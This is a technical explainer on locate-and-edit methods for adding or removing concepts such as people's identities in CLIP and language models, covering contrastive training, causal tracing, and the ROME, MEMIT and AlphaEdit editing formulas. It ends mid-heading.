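# Removing and adding concepts in CLIP and other image encoders by locating and editing them

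## What a contrastive image encoder stores and what an edit must do

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Training brings the arrow for a picture closer to the arrow for its own caption than to the arrows for other captions. An image encoder trained this way is called a contrastive image encoder, and CLIP's is the standard example. Captions on the web often name the people in the pictures, so CLIP learned many people's names as well as objects such as dogs and bicycles.

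Model editing changes what a trained network does on a narrow range of inputs without training it again from scratch. Locate-and-edit methods first find the components that a piece of knowledge depends on, then change only those. The approach comes from work on language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reported that facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle depend on a localised computation in the middle of the network, and altered such facts with rank-one editing, a small change to one weight matrix.

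The idea is hard to apply to CLIP. A language model that has learned where the Space Needle is will write "Seattle" when asked. An image encoder doesn't output text and contains no list of names, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for one to stop recognising a person. The answer depends on how CLIP is used to assign a name to an image.

### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which for an image embedding **v** and a text embedding **t** is

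$$\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf t)=\frac{\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf t}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf t\rVert}.$$

The value runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two arrows, since the division cancels their lengths.

Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, an $N\times N$ grid in which the $N$ diagonal entries belong to the true pairs. Write $s_{ik}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ to caption $k$. For image $i$ the loss is

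$$L^{\text{image}}_{i}=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of all the captions in the batch (the formula that turns scores into probabilities in this way is the softmax). A mirror-image term does the same for caption $i$ against all the images:

$$L^{\text{caption}}_{i}=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}.$$

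The contrastive loss is the average of both terms over the batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, capping the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

The loss requires only that a photograph be more similar to its true caption than to the others, not that the similarity reach any particular value. It also treats a person's name like any other string of words, and the model needs surprisingly few examples to associate a name with a face. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP models up to 30 photographs of a person along with 1,000 candidate names in 21 phrasings. They counted the person as identified if the model chose the right name most often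 under at least one phrasing. A large CLIP model trained on the public LAION-400M collection identified about three in five of the people who appeared only 25 to 50 times among its 400 million pairs. It falsely identified none of the people absent from the data, though only eight were tested. In a more controlled experiment with 2.8 million pairs and 100 absent people, the false-positive rate was below 1.8%. A single captioned photograph in that training data was enough for the model to identify about a quarter of the people.

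### How a name comes out

Zero-shot classification reuses the training task. To label a photograph, one writes the candidate classes as captions ("A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat"), embeds the captions with the text encoder and the photograph with the image encoder, and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. The method is called zero-shot because the model needs no training on those classes. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way.

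Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates a classifier from captions. Each caption's embedding acts as one row of weights, and the image embedding is the input. To classify people, the captions contain their names. With the same celebrity photographs and the same encoder, their model chose the right name for 59.2% of photographs when there were 100 names to choose from, and for 43.3% when there were 1,000.

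In this example with invented figures, a photograph shows a woman named Anna Keller, and the candidate captions contain three names. The multiplier is 100, the highest value that training allowed.

| Name in caption | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller | 0.30 | 98.0% | 0.25 | 24.5% |
| Maria Costa | 0.26 | 1.8% | 0.26 | 66.5% |
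| Joan Reid | 0.24 | 0.2% | 0.24 | 9.0% |

The edit weakens the link between the face and the name Anna Keller but does not remove it. Before the edit, Keller is the top label by a wide margin. Afterwards, her similarity is 0.05 lower and the top label is Maria Costa, which the usual test counts as the model no longer recognising Keller. If Costa is removed from the list, Keller is again the top label, with a similarity of 0.25 against 0.24 for the next name and a probability of 73%.

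The number that fell depends on two vectors, and either could have changed. CLIP recognizes a person by comparing the image encoder's embedding of a face with the text encoder's embedding of a name, so changing either encoder can break recognition. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*: they retrained the text encoder to treat a person's name as if it were "a person", and separately retrained the image encoder to map the person's face to a neutral embedding. They found the image side much harder and attributed this to the variety of angles and lighting in which a face can appear; a name in text has far fewer variants.

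The table does not show some consequences of choosing which side to edit. If only the text vector for "Anna Keller" moves, the similarities to Costa and Reid stay the same, as in the table. Because the image encoder is unchanged, photographs of Keller still lie close to one another, and anyone with a few of them can find more without using her name. If the image vector moves instead, its similarity to every possible caption can change, including "a woman in a red coat", so the edit must also keep those other similarities steady.

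Which encoder to edit also depends on the model that will use it. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025) explain in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* that the image generator Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, while LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures, processes them with a CLIP image encoder. Editing CLIP's text encoder would therefore not stop LLaVA from naming Keller. Cai and colleagues found candidate layers to edit in both encoders.

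### Inside the image encoder

An edit on the image side has to change the network that produces **v**. Radford and colleagues used an older design, the convolutional network, for some of their models, but work on locating knowledge in CLIP mostly deals with the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted this design from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020).

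A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned position vector to record where the patch was. The network also adds a CLS token to the sequence, which doesn't represent any part of the image. It starts out the same for every image, and its final state becomes the image embedding.

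The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens: for the CLS token, a head computes a weight for every token in the sequence, takes the weighted sum, and passes it through a matrix of its own. The MLP layer works on each token separately, with two linear maps and a nonlinear function between them. Neither part overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what was there before, and this running total is the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the update at layer $l$ as

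$$\hat Z^{l}=\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})+\hat Z^{l},$$

where $Z$ holds all the tokens, MSA stands for a layer's attention heads taken together, and a normalisation step is left out for simplicity. After the last layer $L$, a matrix $P$, the final projection, carries the CLS token into the space that images share with text:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,[Z^{L}]_{\text{cls}}.$$

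Since every part only adds to the stream, this expression unrolls into a sum:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}}.$$

The sum gives the question "where does the encoder recognise Keller?" a definite meaning. The dot product with the text vector for her name splits into the same terms, so apart from the division by length, the 0.30 in the example is the sum of positive and negative contributions from each head and each MLP layer. The large version of the vision transformer has 24 layers of 16 heads, so there are 384 heads and 24 MLP layers to search. However, the sum counts only what each part writes directly into the CLS token. A part can also matter by changing what later layers read. For example, an early layer that detects the shape of a face might contribute almost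 nothing directly and still be essential for recognising her.

### Why people want such edits

European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", which Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) interpret as covering the trained model as well as the dataset. Cai and colleagues add copyrighted material to the list of things that may need removing, which would include a studio's cartoon characters. Retraining a model of this scale for each request is impractical, because the largest vision transformer of Radford and colleagues took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

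Other researchers want to correct a model's mistakes. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 100 photographs in which an ordinary image classifier mistook volleyball for basketball. Gandelsman and colleagues removed the attention heads in CLIP that carried a misleading cue. On Waterbirds, a test set of bird photographs with deceptive backgrounds, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 48% to 73%.

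Researchers can also use editing to test a claim that a certain layer holds a certain piece of knowledge. They change the layer and observe what happens, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* did. How much a successful edit proves is disputed. Yang and colleagues point to later work on language models in which finding where a fact is stored was a poor guide to where an edit would succeed.

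### What counts as a successful edit

The standard criteria come from language models. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, imagine a model that still names Theresa May as prime minister of the UK. An edit should make it answer Boris Johnson. It should also change the answer to "Who is the UK PM?", and it should leave alone the question of what team Messi plays for. Mitchell and colleagues call these properties reliability, generality and locality. Their measure of edit success covers the first two at once:

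$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb E_{(x',y')\sim N(x_e,y_e)\cup\{(x_e,y_e)\}}\;\mathbb 1\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta_e}(y\mid x')=y'\}.$$

Here $(x_e,y_e)$ is the edited question with its new answer, $N(x_e,y_e)$ is the set of rewordings, and $p_{\theta_e}$ is the edited model, so ES is the average accuracy over the question and its rewordings. A narrower usage applies edit success only to the edited case and reports generality separately. This suits images better, because a model can easily learn one photograph of a face and fail on another of the same face. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) lists efficacy, paraphrase and specificity as other names for reliability, generality and locality.

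Adding a person to CLIP fits the scheme well. Edit success means the photographs used for the edit lie closer to the new name than to any other. Generality means the same holds for photographs of the person that were not used in the edit, at other ages and in other light. Yang and colleagues, who applied the criteria to vision transformers, count semantically similar images as neighbours, such as those in the same category. For a person, that would be every picture of them.

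Removal fits less well because there is no new answer. An edit succeeds here if the model no longer gives the person's name to photographs in the forget set, the examples it should stop recognizing. The usual measure is forget accuracy, the share of these photographs that the edited model still labels correctly, so lower is better. Keller's photograph in the example above would count as a success, although deleting one rival label would bring her name back. Hintersdorf and colleagues adopt a stricter goal in the 2023 paper, that a person's name should be no more similar to their own photographs than to a stranger's. Generality again requires the same result on photographs outside the forget set.

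Locality requires that an edit leave everything else unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much the model's full probability distributions on unrelated inputs differ before and after the edit. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) counts how often the top answer stays the same. For CLIP, the second measure is less strict. If the similarity between a photograph of Joan Reid and her name drops from 0.30 to 0.27, and no other name scores above 0.27, the top answer stays the same. The image vector may still have changed, which would alter the input to any system that uses it.

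Edits to CLIP can also be checked on both text and images. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), on models that answer questions about pictures, scores generality and locality separately for each. The same split makes sense for a pair of encoders, because an edit might work on every photograph of Keller but fail on a nickname, or leave all other faces intact but damage other names.

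None of these scores is very informative alone. For example, an edit that maps every image to the same vector removes Keller completely, and an edit that does nothing has perfect locality. The choice of unrelated inputs also matters. Mitchell and colleagues draw theirs at random, which for a face edit would mostly yield images such as landscapes and furniture, but the edit is more likely to affect other faces, especially similar ones. The definitions also don't settle what the encoder should do with images that contain both what the edit should change and what it should leave alone, such as a photograph of Keller standing next to Reid.

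## How locate-and-edit works in language models

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which gave locate-and-edit its present form. ROME finds where to edit with a search called causal tracing and computes the change to the weights with a formula. Editing CLIP would also require finding where to edit and a way to make the change there without affecting anything else.

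### Causal tracing

A fact in this work has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model should supply the object. Causal tracing runs the model on the prompt in three ways.

In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as written, and the researchers save every hidden state, meaning the vector for each token after each layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which hides the landmark's identity from the rest of the network. In an example that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The restored run starts from the same noisy input, but at one token $i$ and one layer $l$ the researchers overwrite the hidden state with the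 one they saved from the clean run. All later computation then proceeds as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that single state carried enough information to undo the damage. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}=\mathbb P_{*,\,\text{clean }h_i^{(l)}}[o]-\mathbb P_*[o].$$

Here $o$ is the correct answer, the asterisk marks the corrupted input, and $h_i^{(l)}$ is the restored state. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the fact passes through the network.

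On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. Each token in a GPT model can draw only on earlier ones, so this is the first position where the whole name is available. States at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

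The researchers then restored only the output of the MLP layers, or only that of the attention heads. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also restored whole states while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the effect of the lowest states must depend on the MLP layers in between. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead made no comparable difference. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* concludes that middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and add stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

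When tracing MLP layers, researchers usually restore a window of neighbouring layers at once, often ten, so a peak in the map points to a range of layers rather than a single one.

### The matrix as a memory

ROME edits the matrix $W$, the second of the two linear maps in an MLP layer. It treats the input to $W$ as a key $k$ that represents the subject, and the output $v=Wk$ as a value that represents what the model knows about the subject. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are all the stored keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, ROME assumes that training has found the $W$ that makes $WK$ as close as possible to $V$. Any matrix can be described this way, so the description is not in itself evidence that the model stores facts as key-value pairs. ROME also assumes that adding a single new pair is enough to change a fact.

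Before changing any weights, ROME computes a new key $k_*$ and a new value $v_*$. To get the key, it runs the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the name's last token. Averaging over different texts keeps the key from depending on what comes before the name. ROME then uses gradient descent to find the value, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, such as Paris instead of Seattle. A second term in this search penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a landmark.

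The last step finds a matrix $\hat W$ that sends the new key exactly to the new value and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\hat Wk_*=v_*.$$

Without the constraint, the best matrix is the original $W$, which satisfies $WKK^{\mathsf T}=VK^{\mathsf T}$. Write $C=KK^{\mathsf T}$. The constraint adds one term to this equation, a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ times the new key:

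$$\hat WC=WC+\Lambda k_*^{\mathsf T}.$$

Multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$ gives the update, and inserting the update into $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ gives $\Lambda$:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T},\qquad\Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the layer should output after the edit and the value it outputs now. The change to $W$ is the column $\Lambda$ times the row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}$, so it has rank one. The row determines which inputs the edit affects, because the output for any other key $k$ changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k$. The full list of keys that a model stored in training is unknown, so ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

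The role of $C$ is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix and the layer holds the key $(1,0)$ four times and the key $(0,1)$ once. Then $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the first direction is the common one. The edit should send $k_*=(1,1)$ to $v_*=(1,3)$. At present $Wk_*=(1,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_*=(0.25,1)$, its product with $k_*$ is 1.25, and $\Lambda=(0,2)/1.25=(0,1.6)$. The change is

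$$\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding this update to the identity matrix sends $(1,1)$ to the required $(1,3)$. The output for the common key $(1,0)$ changes by 0.4, and the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ changes by 1.6. If the calculation used the identity matrix for $C$, the second row of the update would be $(1,1)$, and both outputs would change by 1. That also meets the target, but the total squared change over the five stored keys is 5, compared with 3.2 for the first update. ROME puts most of the change in directions where the layer stores least, so the outputs for keys in those directions change most.

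To test ROME, the researchers built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert, with rewordings and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. After single edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on practically all of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the rewordings. For similar subjects, the correct answer remained more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also inserted the facts, but it reduced the score on similar subjects to 40.4%. In one example, a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics, close to its answer before the edit.

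### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact, and repeating it soon causes trouble. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that its performance on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, began to degrade at 32 edits. Their alternative, MEMIT, computes a single update for a whole batch. With the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the new values as columns of $V_1$, the change to a layer is

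$$\Delta=RK_1^{\mathsf T}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\mathsf T})^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-WK_1,$$

where $R$ holds the gaps and $C_0$ is the same kind of statistic as ROME's $C$, multiplied by a weight that says how much the old associations count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue one objective and differ in how strictly they enforce the new facts. ROME demands that the new key reach its value exactly. MEMIT only adds the error on the new facts to the error on the old ones and minimises the sum. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the earlier $C$, MEMIT's second row would be about $(0.22,0.89)$. The new key would reach $(1,2.11)$ instead of $(1,3)$, and both old keys would suffer less.

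MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent finds a hidden state for the subject's last token after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The edit to layer 3 makes up a sixth of the difference between that state and the current one, the edit to layer 4 makes up a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 makes up the rest. The method recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each edit changes the next layer's input.

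After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of rewordings. For similar subjects, the right answer remained more probable 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give.

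### Confining the edit to unused directions

In MEMIT's sum, a large enough error on new facts can outweigh some damage to old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed the trade-off by restricting where the change can go. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that none of these keys use. Those directions form the null space. A projection matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the null space and deletes the rest, so $PK_0=0$. If the edit has the form $\Delta P$, then

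$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0,$$

and the layer's output for every collected key stays exactly as it was. The update resembles MEMIT's, with $P$ inserted:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}}=RK_1^{\mathsf T}P\,(K_pK_p^{\mathsf T}P+K_1K_1^{\mathsf T}P+I)^{-1}.$$

The keys $K_p$ belong to facts from earlier edits, which the method is also designed to protect. The identity matrix $I$ keeps the change small.

The two-dimensional example has no null space, because the stored keys use both directions, so AlphaEdit could not change the layer. If the layer had never stored $(0,1)$, the second direction would be free. Without the term that keeps changes small, the second row of the update would then be $(0,2)$, which gives the new key its target output and leaves the common key's output unchanged. But a fact whose key lay entirely along $(1,0)$ would be impossible to edit. Real layers fall between these two cases.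 Each direction has an eigenvalue that measures how much the collected keys use it. Eigenvalues are hardly ever exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01, which makes the protection approximate in practice. Researchers have since applied the null-space idea to vision transformers.

In a test that inserted 2,000 facts into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 100 at a time, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. The gap was much smaller on GPT-J, at 99.8% and 98.6%. Llama 3's score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys in its sample, and a similar subject may have a key that is close to the edited one but missing from the sample. Look-alikes would pose the same problem in a face edit.

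### Whether the location matters

The tests in the ROME paper seemed to support causal tracing. On average across many facts, edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best when made in the middle layers that tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues asked whether this also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places one fact at layer 6 and another at layer 17, then editing layer 6 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

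They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five layers at a time. They applied ROME separately at nine layers from the first to the last and measured each edit's success as the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

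These figures look starker than they are because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But the result also held for rewordings and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, and for a second set of facts. Hase and colleagues also tested fine-tuning and MEMIT, and they varied the task. In one variant, they erased a fact without supplying a new answer, which is closer to making CLIP forget a person. Across all combinations of method and task, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

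*Does Localization Inform Editing?* proposes that a fact builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing finds where the information is during normal operation, which isn't necessarily the best place to replace it. The paper still credits tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

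Later work has mostly added to the doubts. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such methods, causal tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing strength and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers, but the relationship depended on the model. The researchers chose their editing layers by testing edits directly.

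Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, had similarly applied ROME's formula to each encoder layer of a translation model in turn, and found only a few layers where it worked. So location can matter a great deal even when tracing is a poor way to find it. The side effects were also larger than in GPT. After one edit, the model's score on a standard translation test fell from 32.9 to between 29.8 and 32.6. For one task, it fell to 17.4 when they left out a step that randomly drops part of the update.

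A successful edit is weak evidence that the information was stored at the edited location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, computed the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. So if editing a particular layer of CLIP removes a face well, that layer is a useful place to edit, but the face may not have been stored there.

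### One direction, one name

A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction, from subject to object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* acknowledges that changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, so altering both takes two edits. MEMIT has the same limit. In Meng and colleagues' example, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" must be edited separately.

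This follows from the formula, because the edit acts on inputs that resemble $k_*$, which is computed from the tokens of the subject's name. A prompt that describes the subject without naming it produces a different key, so the edit to $W$ may have little effect. Informal tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J support this. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about Rome when the prompt named the tower, but it still wrote about the Colosseum when the prompt was about Rome's sights. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but the model reverted to French when the prompt identified her by a film she had appeared in.

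The effects of an edit don't follow meaning very well either. Changing where a model says "cheese" comes from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for it, but did shift the probabilities for cheddar and other varieties. Whether a related word changes seems to depend on how close its key is to the key of the edited word. In an image encoder, an edit built from frontal photographs of a face could similarly fail to change the same face in profile, or could affect a stranger with similar features.

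### After thousands of edits

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerns what happens when edits accumulate. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both fail after 2,000 sequential edits, with losses in both edit success and general language ability, while making 10,000 edits together in a joint update still works. Requests to remove people from a model would arrive in sequence. An operator who kept the original weights could avoid some of the damage by recomputing all the edits as one batch each time a new request came in.

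In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated Fang and colleagues' experiments and extended them to 10,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of edited prompts on which each model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
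| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The scores at 2,000 edits closely match the original ones. By 5,000 edits, all four models are at chance. GPT-J's return to 97.8% is odd, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is a real recovery or an evaluation error. General abilities also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000.

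They also found that after 2,000 edits, the original scale, the models wrote incoherent text even though their scores for edit success, rewordings and similar subjects were as good as Fang and colleagues had reported. A fault in the published code may be partly responsible. Those scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can score well even when much else has gone wrong. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, a normalisation step after the MLP layer rescales its output, which may break the assumption that a change to $W$ passes straight into the residual stream.

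Two papers link the collapse to changes in the weights. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that the edited matrices grow abnormally large as editing success falls. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that repeated edits disrupt a matrix's dominant singular directions, the ones along which it acts most strongly, and that general ability declines as this happens. The first paper's remedy, norm anchoring, showed no clear degradation over runs of 19,086 and 20,877 single edits. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, largely preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Both results come from the methods' own developers, and longer runs could still reveal problems, as they did for AlphaEdit.

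## Finding where an image encoder recognises an entity

In March 2021, before ROME existed, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* described single neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one person or character in almost any form. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied convolutional versions of CLIP, where a neuron is one output channel of the last convolutional layer and a high value means the neuron is responding. They took the word "multimodal" from neuroscience, where a 2005 study had found cells in the human brain that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

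CLIP's Spider-Man neuron fires for photographs of the hero in costume, comic drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". It also fires for other heroes and villains from the same films and comics. To measure how selective such neurons are, Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images that drove its activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron also fired, more weakly, for photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who worked closely with him.

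Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, so switching off a single neuron would rarely be a suitable way to make CLIP forget someone. A combination of neurons represents each of these people, and the same neurons help to represent others. The Trump neuron, for instance, contributes to recognising Pence, and a neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for Jennifer Aniston. Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they studied.

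OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco. However, the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no neat combination of "California" and "city" neurons that represented it. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction across many neurons, or as some more complex shape.

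Lists of the images that make a neuron fire also don't show how much the embedding depends on that neuron. This dependence is easier to measure in a vision transformer, because the embedding is a sum of contributions from the model's components.

### What the attention heads write

Gandelsman and colleagues split the attention terms of that sum further, by head and by token. For layer $l$, the contribution to the embedding is

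$$P[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the state of token $i$ when it enters layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives that token when it updates the CLS token, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the head's value-output matrix. Each term is a vector in the space that images share with text. Its dot product with the text vector for "Anna Keller" is the amount that one head adds to her score from one patch of the photograph.

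Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to find out which terms matter. They replaced a term with its average over the ImageNet validation images, which removed its information about the particular image, and measured the fall in zero-shot accuracy. Replacing every MLP term at once lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in a large model and from 70.22% to 67.04% in a smaller one. Replacing the attention terms made little difference until the replacements reached the last four layers, where accuracy fell sharply. In the large model, those layers contain 64 of the 384 heads.

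They then labelled these late heads by searching a pool of sentences for the ones whose text vectors best explained how each head's output varied. Some heads specialised in colours, shapes, counting, locations or letters. The pool consisted of general image descriptions, so the labels provide little information about particular people.

A single late attention head can sometimes determine a model's prediction. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph and Nanda (2024) give an example from an ordinary image classifier, where replacing one layer-11 head's output at the CLS token flipped the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. This was one demonstration, and they list as an open problem whether the head plays the same role in other pictures of cats and dogs.

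The ablations of Gandelsman and colleagues measure direct effects only. They changed a term in the final sum, while the later layers still received the component's real output. An MLP layer can therefore look unimportant because its contribution reaches the CLS token through an attention head. The formula makes this visible if one writes out what a patch token contains:

$$z_i^{l-1}=z_i^{0}+\sum_{k<l}\Big([\mathrm{MSA}^{k}]_i+[\mathrm{MLP}^{k}]_i\Big).$$

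$z_i^{l-1}$ includes everything that earlier MLP layers wrote into patch $i$, and the decomposition credits it to the head that carries it onward. Suppose the MLP in layer 20 adds a vector to a patch on Keller's face. A head in layer 23 gives that patch a weight of 0.4, and its matrix turns the added vector into one whose dot product with her text vector is 0.2. The decomposition credits the resulting 0.08 of her score to the head and none of it to the MLP, even though the 0.08 would disappear without the MLP's output. A large direct effect is therefore good evidence that a component matters, but a small one is very weak evidence either way.

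### MLP layers as key-value memories

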